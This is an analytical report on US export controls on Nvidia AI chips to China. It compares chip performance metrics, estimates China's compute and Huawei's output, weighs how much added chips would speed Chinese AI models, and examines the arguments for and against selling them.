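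The latest figure is higher, with Nvidia selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 before it stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne. That is about 2.2% of Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter. China once accounted for 13% of the company's revenue. If the 25% tariff applied to the full sale price, the government would have collected about $600 million.

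Sales were low mainly because of Beijing. At the end of July 2025, within weeks of the H20's release, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. They treated the H200 similarly. Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April 2026 that China's central government had not let companies buy the chips because it wanted them to keep investing in their own industry. One source in the Reuters story in Daily Sabah said a change on the American side had also helped deter Chinese buyers, but it remains unclear what changed.

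The American tariff, a legal device for collecting 25% of the revenue, added to Beijing's reluctance and may therefore have reduced that revenue. Because the chips had to pass through the United States, Chinese officials worried that someone might tamper with them or add hidden vulnerabilities on the way. New supply-chain security rules from China's cabinet, the State Council, had also prompted a government-wide search for risky foreign dependencies.

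Chinese officials disagreed about American chips, and the country's AI companies wanted them. Lizzi Lee, also of the Asia Society Policy Institute, described in DigiChina a contest between "security hawks", who would accept the chips only as a stopgap, and "development boosters", who worried more about the shortage of compute. She proposed judging the contest by how many H200s entered China. By that test the boosters made some progress over the summer. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) summarises a report in The Information that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others in July that they could apply for limited numbers of H200s to train models but should prefer Chinese chips for running them. The total might be fewer than 200,000 chips, about a quarter of what the American licences allowed.

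By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Two people told Reuters that another 600,000 were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Judging by the prices AsiaOne reports, a server with eight H200s cost roughly $300,000 in China a year earlier, so 600,000 chips would be worth more than $20 billion. Nvidia's licensed sales for the two quarters to October were less than $3.3 billion. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the stock, or perhaps the two sources had the number wrong. Nvidia's sales figures are the safer guide to what China had paid for, and they suggest tens of thousands of chips, or a little over 100,000 at most.

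Chinese companies were much keener on the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that Nvidia can sell within the export rules. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them. At list price, the order would cost over $35 billion, more than ten times what Nvidia had earned from licensed H200 sales to China.

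## How much more powerful are the chips the letter wanted withheld?

Nvidia's B200, the standard Blackwell chip, has about 2.3 times the raw computing power of the H200 and about 15 times that of the H20. Neither ratio is close to the "up to eight times" in Tokuda's letter. Maui Now paraphrased the claim without naming the older chip, the task or the source, and the figure has no apparent published source. Some comparisons give a ratio near eight, but they mix number formats or use a chip that Nvidia stopped selling to China in 2023.

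### How the rules score a chip

AI chips can work with numbers stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them each second, so a manufacturer could make a chip look twice as fast by quoting its speed on numbers half as long. Total processing performance (TPP) corrects for this by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length. If a chip handles several lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

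Nvidia's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) lists two speeds on 8-bit numbers for a server with eight B200 chips, 72,000 and 36,000 trillion operations a second. The higher speed assumes sparse data, in which zeros follow a regular pattern that lets the chip skip half the multiplications. Few models are arranged that way, and the US rules use the lower, "dense" speed. That is 4,500 trillion operations a second for each chip, which multiplied by 8 bits gives a TPP of 36,000. On 4-bit numbers each chip does 9,000 trillion operations a second, which gives the same TPP.

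The newer B300 is 50% faster than the B200 on 4-bit numbers, at 13,500 trillion operations a second, but no faster on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*. Its TPP, calculated from the 4-bit speed, is 13,500 × 4, or 54,000. Glenn Lockwood, who compiles notes on computing hardware, also lists a faster version that does 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 60,000.

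Under a rule BIS issued in November 2026, the chips in a data centre that serves Chinese companies need a licence if their combined TPP is above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 330 B200s or 760 H200s.

### The chips compared

The TPP figures below are for dense data. The last column applies the two ceilings in the January 2026 rule, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6.5 terabytes a second.

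| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Would the January rule admit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | 96 | 4.0 | Under both ceilings, but no quota |
| H200 | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 | Yes |
| B30A (as reported) | 30,000 | 144 | 4.0 | No |
| B200 | 36,000 | 180 | 8.0 | No |
| B300 | 54,000 to 60,000 | 268 | about 8 | No |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 13,600 | 128 | 3.2 | Does not apply |

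The H20 is weak enough for the rule but has no quota, because Nvidia made it only for China. In October 2025, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues), a report for the think tank the Institute for Progress, compared the B30A with the 910C, then Huawei's best chip. Huawei has since introduced the Ascend 950, so the 910C row is about a year out of date.

The B30A's figures come from press reports that Nvidia planned to build it from half a B300. It would have half the memory and one processor instead of two, but Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia’s new B30A chip* reports that engineers kept the fast links for joining many chips together. Adamson and colleagues calculated that the B30A would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20 and have almost twice the TPP of the H100.

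Both comparisons depend on the B30A's speed with 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, the B30A would have half the speed of a B300, or 2,250 to 2,500 trillion operations a second, for a score of only 18,000 to 20,000. That would make it at most about a quarter more powerful on 8-bit work than the H200 Trump has already approved, and its memory would be slower. Adamson and colleagues put its reported price at about $22,500, when an H200 cost $40,000 or more, so the B30A would still be a better buy.

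### Where "eight times" might come from

The letter compared the chips with "older processors sold to China", a description that fits at least three kinds of chip. If the signers meant the H20, their figure is much too low for raw computing power, because the B200 is 15 times as powerful and the B300 at least 22 times. If they meant the H200, their figure is too high, because the B200 is 2.3 times as powerful and the B300 between 3.4 and 3.8 times.

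The remaining candidate for a baseline is the A800, which Nvidia sold to China until the rules changed in October 2023. It calculates as fast as the A100, with a TPP of about 5,000. The B200's TPP is 7.2 times that. The faster B300 on Lockwood's list does 5,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, giving it a TPP of 40,000, eight times the A800's. But few people worried about a concession in 2026 would choose the A800 as their baseline.

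The B300 also comes out close to eight times as fast as the H200 if the two chips are compared in different number formats. The H200, like other Hopper chips, has no special circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so a developer might run a model in 4 bits on a Blackwell chip like the B300 and in 8 bits on an H200. The B300 then does 13,500 to 15,000 trillion operations a second against the H200's 1,979 trillion, or 6.8 to 7.6 times as many. This comparison is fair if the model works just as well in 4 bits, which is more often true when running a finished model than when training one.

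Some published estimates for running models are higher than eight times. When Trump approved the H200, The Express Tribune (2025) reported that Blackwell was about 1.5 times as fast for training and five times as fast for running models, and perhaps ten times as fast on some workloads. The Standard's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* attributed the first two figures to the Institute for Progress. The Washington Times (2025) described the H200 as "about 10 times less powerful" than Blackwell, without specifying a workload.

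Nvidia advertises up to 11 times the performance of the previous generation for running models, but only up to 2.6 times for training. In its comparison on reasoning tasks, the B300 uses 4-bit numbers and the H100 uses 8-bit numbers, and the two chips use different software to divide up the work. The results are also projections rather than measurements.

The signers probably took their "eight" from a comparison of this kind, though that is a guess. The words "up to" make the claim defensible for running some models, but it greatly overstates Blackwell's advantage over the H200 in training. This matters because the signers were warning about China's progress in AI, which depends on training new models as well as running them.

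### Why one ratio misleads

In training, a chip processes large batches of text at once and uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations. Training speed therefore usually depends on how fast the chip calculates, which makes TPP a reasonable first guide.

A chip running a finished model writes an answer one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each piece it has to read the model's numbers from memory again. Suppose a model has 100 billion numbers of 8 bits each, or 100 gigabytes. An H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so it can write at most 48 pieces of one answer a second. A B200 can write at most 80, or 1.7 times as many. Memory speed sets this limit, so the B200's extra calculating power doesn't raise it.

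Companies get around the limit by answering many users at once, so each reading of the model serves all of them. Calculating power then starts to matter again, but so does memory size, because the chip has to store working data for every user.

TPP can miss large differences between chips. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because the company changed only the memory. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Christmas Present* simulated both chips running a model with 405 billion parameters and found that the H200 answered each user 43% faster, matching its gain in memory bandwidth. The cost also fell by about two-thirds, because the larger memory let each chip serve more users at once. BIS's January rule limits both TPP and memory bandwidth, which together measure a chip better than TPP alone.

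It would take about 152,000 H20s to match 10,000 B200s in raw calculation, but only 20,000 in memory bandwidth. Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Adamson and colleagues accepted that ranking for training but rated the chip among the best for running models efficiently at scale.

The speed of the links between chips also affects the performance of a large cluster. Each H200 can send and receive 900 gigabytes a second over its direct links to other chips, and each B200 1,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to report this speed, but the January rule sets no limit on it.

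Good links can partly make up for weak chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384 of its 910C chips and outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, but only by using more than five times as many chips, as the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) pointed out in a letter to Lutnick. The best Blackwell servers also do 2.5 times as much calculation per watt as CloudMatrix, according to Adamson and colleagues.

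### Matching 10,000 B200s

A Chinese developer would need about 22,800 H200s to match the raw computing power of 10,000 B200s (10,000 × 36,000 ÷ 15,800), but only about 16,700 to match their memory bandwidth.

The B200s would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, and the H200s about 2,850. Nvidia puts the maximum power of a B200 server at 14.3 kilowatts, and Adamson and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts for an H200 server. The B200 cluster would therefore draw up to 18 megawatts and the H200 cluster up to 29, not counting cooling. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, supplying the extra 11 megawatts all year would cost about $10 million.

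The servers matter much more to the cost. Adamson and colleagues estimated that a Blackwell chip cost about $45,800 on average in 2025, and assumed that a server of eight top-end chips costs about ten times as much as one chip. On those figures, the B200 servers would cost about $570 million. AsiaOne's figures imply a Chinese price of roughly $300,000 per H200 server, at which the H200 servers would cost about $850 million. At the May 2025 price of $400,000 to $500,000 each, they would cost between $1.1 billion and $1.4 billion. With H200s, the developer would also have to buy network equipment for more than twice as many chips.

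So the cluster of older chips would cost at least 1.5 times as much, and perhaps more than twice as much. A former White House and Commerce Department official, quoted by Responsible Statecraft, said that with unfettered access to the H200 China could build frontier-scale supercomputers at a "moderately higher cost" than with Blackwell, which fits the lower estimate better. A well-funded company could pay either amount. It would be harder to get 22,800 chips instead of 10,000, and to spread a training run across them without losing too much time to communication between them.

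The B30A would leave a smaller gap. Adamson and colleagues compared a B300 cluster with a B30A cluster of equal peak speed and memory bandwidth, which would need twice as many chips. They estimated that the B30A cluster would cost 1.1 times as much for servers, twice as much for networking and 0.8 times as much for energy. In a typical B300 cluster these make up 71%, 19% and 10% of the cost, so the overall ratio is:

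0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24

On these assumptions, a chip half as powerful would raise the price of a frontier-class cluster by only about a quarter. Trump's proposal to cut Blackwell's performance by "30% to 50%" would therefore have been a much weaker restriction than it sounds, unless the government also limited how many chips China could buy. The estimate depends on a reported price for a chip whose design Nvidia had not finalised. It also uses peak 4-bit speed, so it is most relevant to developers who can work in that format.

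### Rubin

Rubin has succeeded Blackwell as Nvidia's newest generation of chips. Nvidia says Rubin is ramping up to full production and manufacturers are already shipping systems. According to preliminary specifications, each Rubin chip can perform 17,500 trillion dense operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 140,000, 3.9 times the B200's. Its memory holds 288 gigabytes and has a bandwidth of 22 terabytes a second, 2.75 times the B200's bandwidth.

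The gain again depends on the number format. On 16-bit numbers, Rubin does 4,000 trillion operations a second, only 1.8 times as many as the B200. Nvidia also advertises that Rubin will produce ten times the B200's output when running models, but that projection uses sparse arithmetic for Rubin and dense arithmetic for the B200.

If the signers wanted to withhold America's "very best" chips, by September 2026 that meant Rubin more than the Blackwell chips they named. A sale of full-strength B200s would have given China chips one generation behind the newest, while the H200 is two behind. Rubin's TPP is 8.8 times the H200's, which is closer to the letter's "eight" times than the ratio for any Blackwell chip when it and the H200 are compared in the same number format.

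## Would more American chips speed up China's AI?

More American chips would very probably speed up China's AI developers, but the size of the effect depends on how many chips arrive and who gets them. Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones, and DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, calls access to compute its biggest constraint. Yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months on most tests, so progress can't depend on compute alone. The H200 sales of 2026 don't settle how much more chips would help, because so few of the chips reached China.

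### Counting the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counts compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same calculating power. An H200 counts as one and a B200 as about 2.5. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, so it overstates how well Chinese chips perform in practice and understates how well the H20 runs models.

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count every chip available to Chinese companies, at home or abroad, and put the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

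| Source of compute | Estimate | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales data |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Simulation |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Sales data |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

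Just over half of the total comes from simulations, in which the author gave each unknown quantity a plausible range and a computer drew values from those ranges 200,000 times. The results change easily. News of one large smuggling case raised the 2025 smuggling estimate from 240,000 to 312,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 for all smuggling through 2025, almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's.

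Two checks suggest that the total is roughly right. Nick Corvino, another ChinaTalk writer, made a separate estimate based on how much compute China's models would need, and also reached about 2.8 million. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If officials were counting 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are inside China.

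ChinaTalk compares its figure with a world total of about 20 million, which would give China 14%. The American total is harder to estimate, but Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That would be about 14 million H100-equivalents, or five times China's total and nearly eight times the amount inside China. The American and Chinese totals overlap, since some of these companies rent chips to Chinese customers. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* implies a slightly wider gap, because its proposed target of 8 or 9 to 1 would be a little below the current ratio.

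### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, would produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia would produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the estimate's range. Nvidia would add more computing power that year than the whole world had in ChinaTalk's comparison.

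Epoch AI modelled Huawei's output from its supply of memory, and the result matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. High-bandwidth memory limits output the most, and China's leading producer, CXMT, has only begun to make it in quantity. Before the United States restricted exports of this memory in December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, which is better suited to processing a prompt than to generating the answer. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

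Low manufacturing yield, the share of dies (pieces of silicon) that work, also holds Huawei back. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines and fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. Huawei could make up for this with larger dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random and half of 400-square-millimetre dies work, only about a third of 665-square-millimetre dies will. The new Ascend 950 has dies of roughly the smaller size and the older 910C has dies of roughly the larger. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller size to improve yield. As a result, the new chip has about half the computing power of an H100, while the older one has about three-quarters.

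SMIC's total capacity seems to be less of a problem. In SemiAnalysis's baseline forecast, Huawei's AI chips would use at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month. By a conservative estimate, SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026.

Chinese customers want more AI chips than Huawei can supply, so in September 2026 the company put off selling them abroad (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, the version with high-bandwidth memory, at a new site in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That would be half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported American chip adds to China's compute instead of replacing a Chinese chip.

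### Huawei's site at Horinger

Satellite pictures provide a way to check these estimates without relying on sales figures. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units on each building, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate how much electricity the computers inside could use. They then assumed each building was filled with the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened.

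By this method, the three buildings in operation hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The cooling towers are clearly visible, but the number and type of chips are inferred.

The largest sites are also a better guide to how concentrated a country's chips are than to how many it has, since the same number of chips could be spread over many sites. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. At 14 times Horinger's size, Colossus 2 would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's spring estimate for all Chinese-made chips. Huawei is still building at Horinger, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects only 141,000 H100-equivalents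 there in early 2028.

### What forecasters expected from H200 sales

In December 2025, as Trump was deciding whether to approve H200 sales to China, the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated their effect in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). IFP compared how much of the computing power manufactured in 2026 each country would get, excluding chips they already had. The figures below show how many times more the United States would get than China. They depend on whether American developers use Blackwell chips for 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic.

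| Scenario | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 | 49 |
| Unlimited H200 sales, low Chinese demand | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited H200 sales, high Chinese demand | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The bottom two rows depend on assumptions about Chinese buyers. IFP assumed that they would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on the cut-down Blackwell B30A, with up to $15 billion of help from the government, and that they would also smuggle in some Blackwells. It expected Chinese companies to buy in large volumes because China had no rival to the H200 and had not restricted it. In some scenarios, Nvidia's suppliers couldn't expand, so each H200 made for China used capacity that would have made Blackwells for America and its allies.

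The Blackwell scenarios are more relevant to the letter. IFP estimated in an earlier Blackwell report that selling the B30A would cut the American advantage from 31 times to less than 4 times. In the most aggressive case, which included comparable chips from other American companies, China would get 1.1 times as much new compute as the United States.

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Nvidia would sell China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He estimated that the first year's sales alone would give China more compute than it could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. To avoid overstating the effect of the sales, he used his high estimates of Huawei's output, 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Epoch AI later put Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million chips, half of them with slower memory. By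 that figure, 3 million H200s would have more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

Actual sales were far below these numbers. Nvidia's accounts suggest that China had paid for at most a little over 100,000 H200s by late October 2026. That is about a thirtieth of McGuire's figure for the year, and would add less than 4% to ChinaTalk's total for China. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that the January rule would allow far more, about 890,000 chips. Chinese orders for the weaker RTX Pro 5500 would add to the total if Nvidia fills them.

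The low sales count against the assumption that China would buy all the chips it could, but they don't refute the forecasts, which described what would happen if it bought millions. McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. When the better chip became available, Chinese officials held most of it back too. They may have been waiting for Blackwell, but ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* records another reason in Chinese commentary. After Washington cut off the H20 without warning in April 2025, some writers feared depending again on a supplier that could stop deliveries at any time.

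### How far behind the models are

Most measurements of the gap between Chinese and American models compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through their developers. This is a reasonable proxy because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, but it leaves out any unreleased models.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models released since January 2026 lagged American ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. That lag was about as large as the improvement from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

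The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that they performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

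The scores behind these lags are measurements, so they are more reliable than the compute totals. But a benchmark covers only a set of tasks, and developers can train models to do well on it. The lags also do not show the effect of H200 sales. Epoch AI published its four-month figure in May 2026, when no Chinese buyer had yet received a licensed H200.

### Why a large gap in chips makes a small gap in models

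Compute alone would predict a much longer lag. According to McGuire, the compute used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If nothing else mattered, a country with 1/R of its rival's compute would trail by the time compute takes to grow R-fold, which is

ln R ÷ ln 4.2 years.

For a fivefold gap that comes to 13 months, and for a tenfold gap to 19. The measured lags are four to seven.

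Part of the explanation is that national totals don't show how much compute any one developer can use. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute isn't used by the top laboratories, so America's advantage in chips doesn't all go into its best models. Developers also use a lot of compute to find out what works. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its compute for research rather than for training or running its public models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A company a few months behind can skip many experiments that failed, because it can see which approaches its rivals adopted.

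Chinese developers can also learn from rivals' models through distillation, in which they train their own model on a stronger model's answers to their questions. This gives them some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without the cost. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers get from their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation. It singles out distillation because it may contribute a great deal and American companies could act against it. Some companies have already done so. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release partly because safeguards against distillation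 had become more effective.

Chinese developers have also designed models that need less compute. In November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The company claims that a new design lets the model match others three to four times as large. Compute shortages give Chinese developers a strong reason to look for such savings.

Chinese AI developers already use a lot of American hardware. ChinaTalk estimates that about two-thirds of China's compute comes from foreign chips that companies bought legally, smuggled in or use remotely. Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, but couldn't complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers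 to help, and went back to Nvidia.

A lag of months on benchmarks can also hide a larger gap in use. The Carnegie Endowment describes a cycle in which more chips make better products, whose revenue pays for more research. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, similarly thought the long-term contest depended more on economics than on ability. He thought closed developers might pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users. If he is right, China's shortage of chips may hold it back more in the future than today's benchmarks suggest.

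### What Chinese developers say

According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly called compute its biggest constraint, most recently in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. The next month, several Chinese technology leaders publicly played down the idea that they were about to overtake the United States, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

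The most specific evidence comes from unnamed people familiar with the plans of Moonshot and Z.AI. Reporters cited them in November 2026, a week after new American limits on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres took effect. The Business Times reports that Moonshot, which normally releases a major model every six months, expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.AI had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but the restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

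Moonshot's estimate is arithmetically plausible if the company has about half its compute abroad. It is also the closest thing to direct support for the letter's claim that withholding chips slows China down. But it is a forecast that unnamed people relayed to reporters, and the company would benefit if Washington relaxed the rules. The estimate also concerns chips that Moonshot already uses, and losing those could disrupt its work more than a new shipment would speed it up.

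Some evidence, however, suggests that more American chips would make less difference. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible, along with leaked remarks about Huawei's systems by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. If Chinese companies can train large models this way, they can do without American chips, though it would take more time and money. Huawei's limited output would still restrict how many could do so at once.

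Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations go further than the letter, calling the controls "the only U.S. policy capable of slowing China's AI progress". But safeguards against distillation also caused a delay at Z.AI, which suggests that other policies could work too. American companies adopted those safeguards themselves, but Congress or the President could require them.

### Adding B200s to China's total

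If Trump had let Nvidia sell China 100,000 B200s, each equivalent to 2.5 H100s, they would have added 250,000 H100-equivalents to the total of 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated. That is an increase of 9%, though it could be anywhere from 5% to 14% because the total is uncertain. Huawei would need more than three months to make as much compute at its 2026 rate.

The table extends the calculation to larger sales. Its last column uses the formula above to convert the extra compute into the number of months leading training runs would take to grow by the same proportion.

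| B200s sold | H100-equivalents added | Increase in China's total | Huawei production, at 2026 rate | Months of frontier growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 250,000 | 9% | 3.4 months | 0.7 |
| 500,000 | 1.25 million | 45% | 17 months | 3.1 |
| 1 million | 2.5 million | 89% | 34 months | 5.3 |

So 100,000 B200s spread evenly over China's developers would be worth about three weeks. A million would be worth more than five months, longer than the whole lag on general benchmarks. These figures are rough, because the formula treats compute as the only input and the measured lags show that it isn't. They also assume that every chip adds to China's total. A buyer who would otherwise have smuggled in Blackwells or rented them abroad would gain less.

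Who gets the chips could matter more than how many there are. If a single developer with a cluster the size of Horinger received all 100,000 B200s, its compute would quadruple, which by the same formula is worth almost a year. McGuire made a similar point about the H200, saying that Chinese companies would probably put the chips in a few large clusters because training is easiest when the chips are all in one place.

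The same 100,000 chips would provide only about 1% of the computing power Nvidia was due to produce in 2026, so losing them would barely slow American developers as a group, even with chips in short supply.

### Is there evidence of military use?

The case that American chips would strengthen China's armed forces rests mainly on inference. IAPS concluded that H200 sales would help military users whom the rules exclude, because officials can't feasibly control who gets access to the chips or what they do with them. That worry is reasonable because the system relies so heavily on buyers' assurances, but it is a prediction, as was the government's 2025 warning about the use of H20s in supercomputers.

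No public record appears to show a Chinese military unit using a licensed H200. This is weak evidence that none has, because buyers had the chips for only a few months before Nvidia stopped shipping them, and an army would be unlikely to disclose that it was using them.

The armed forces can also benefit from chips they don't own. When a Chinese company trains an open-weight model on American hardware, military engineers can download the model like anyone else. Some of these models are already useful for cyberattacks. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each.

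## What is the case for selling, and how is it answered?

Even the best-known advocate of selling AI chips to China wants some limits. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. But he also said America does best when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology", and he includes China in that. His company would profit from the sales, so his factual claims need checking. Some members of Congress and independent analysts make similar arguments without that financial interest.

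### Keeping Chinese developers on American chips

David Sacks, as the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar, set out the theory behind the administration's sales. According to Lawfare, he thought it better to have Chinese AI run on American chips, preserving American leverage, than to give China a reason to build its own. The theory relies on switching being difficult. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's own software, CUDA, so a company that moves to Huawei must rewrite and retest much of its work. The longer it stays with Nvidia, the more it would have to redo. The National (2025) quoted Huang as saying that America wins by "racing ahead and winning developers".

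AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared this strategy to a drug dealer's, in which Nvidia would "hook" China and so gain power over it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, doubts that it can work. He wrote in January 2026 that the Chinese "are determined to develop their native chip industry one way or another", and that American chips would give them a big boost in the years before they succeed. Amodei also has a commercial interest, opposed to Huang's, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

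Beijing's actions since then fit Amodei's view better. Nvidia disclosed that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s its licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge related to the chip in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). China also wanted independence before the controls existed. Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under Biden, told Congress that China began a concerted push more than a decade ago to dominate new technologies and their supply chains, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*.

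The theory also has an internal difficulty. China's dependence gives Washington leverage only if Washington might cut off the supply, and that possibility makes Chinese officials want their own chips. They saw Washington cut off the H20 in April 2025. To keep China dependent for long, the United States would have to convince Beijing that it would never use that leverage.

Still, Chinese companies find it hard to leave Nvidia, as DeepSeek did when it failed to train a model on Huawei's chips. Sales can probably delay the switch to Chinese chips while developers are free to choose, but can't do much if the government chooses for them.

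### A protected market for Huawei

Huang's favourite argument is that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei a protected home market in which to build up its scale, technology and standards. EconoTimes reports that he made it in remarks prepared for two House committees on 1 December 2026. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he said. He was referring to mobile networks, where Huawei became the world's largest equipment supplier with the help of its huge home market, while the United States had no comparable company.

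Huang has been making this case since at least May 2025, when he called the controls a failure at a news conference. He said they had given China's chip companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to move faster, according to Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’*. He also said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, Axios (2025) reported. Customers with no alternative help a supplier in a way that money can't, because they find faults in its software and keep using it until the supplier fixes them.

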